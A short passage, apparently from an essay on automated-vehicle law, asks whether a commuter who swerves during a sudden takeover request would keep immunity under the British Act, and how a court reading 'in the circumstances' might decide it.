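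The British Act would give less protection in this version, too, because the commuter could face prosecution for trying to avoid the trailer but would be immune if they had kept reading. Yet people in takeover experiments often change lanes without checking properly, so ordinary people are likely to do the same when a car gives them only seconds.

Whether the commuter kept the immunity would depend largely on how a court read the words "in the circumstances". If the court compared the commuter with a careful driver who had been watching the road, the commuter would probably lose the immunity and become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. If it compared the commuter with a careful person who had been lawfully using a tablet until four seconds earlier, the immunity could still apply.
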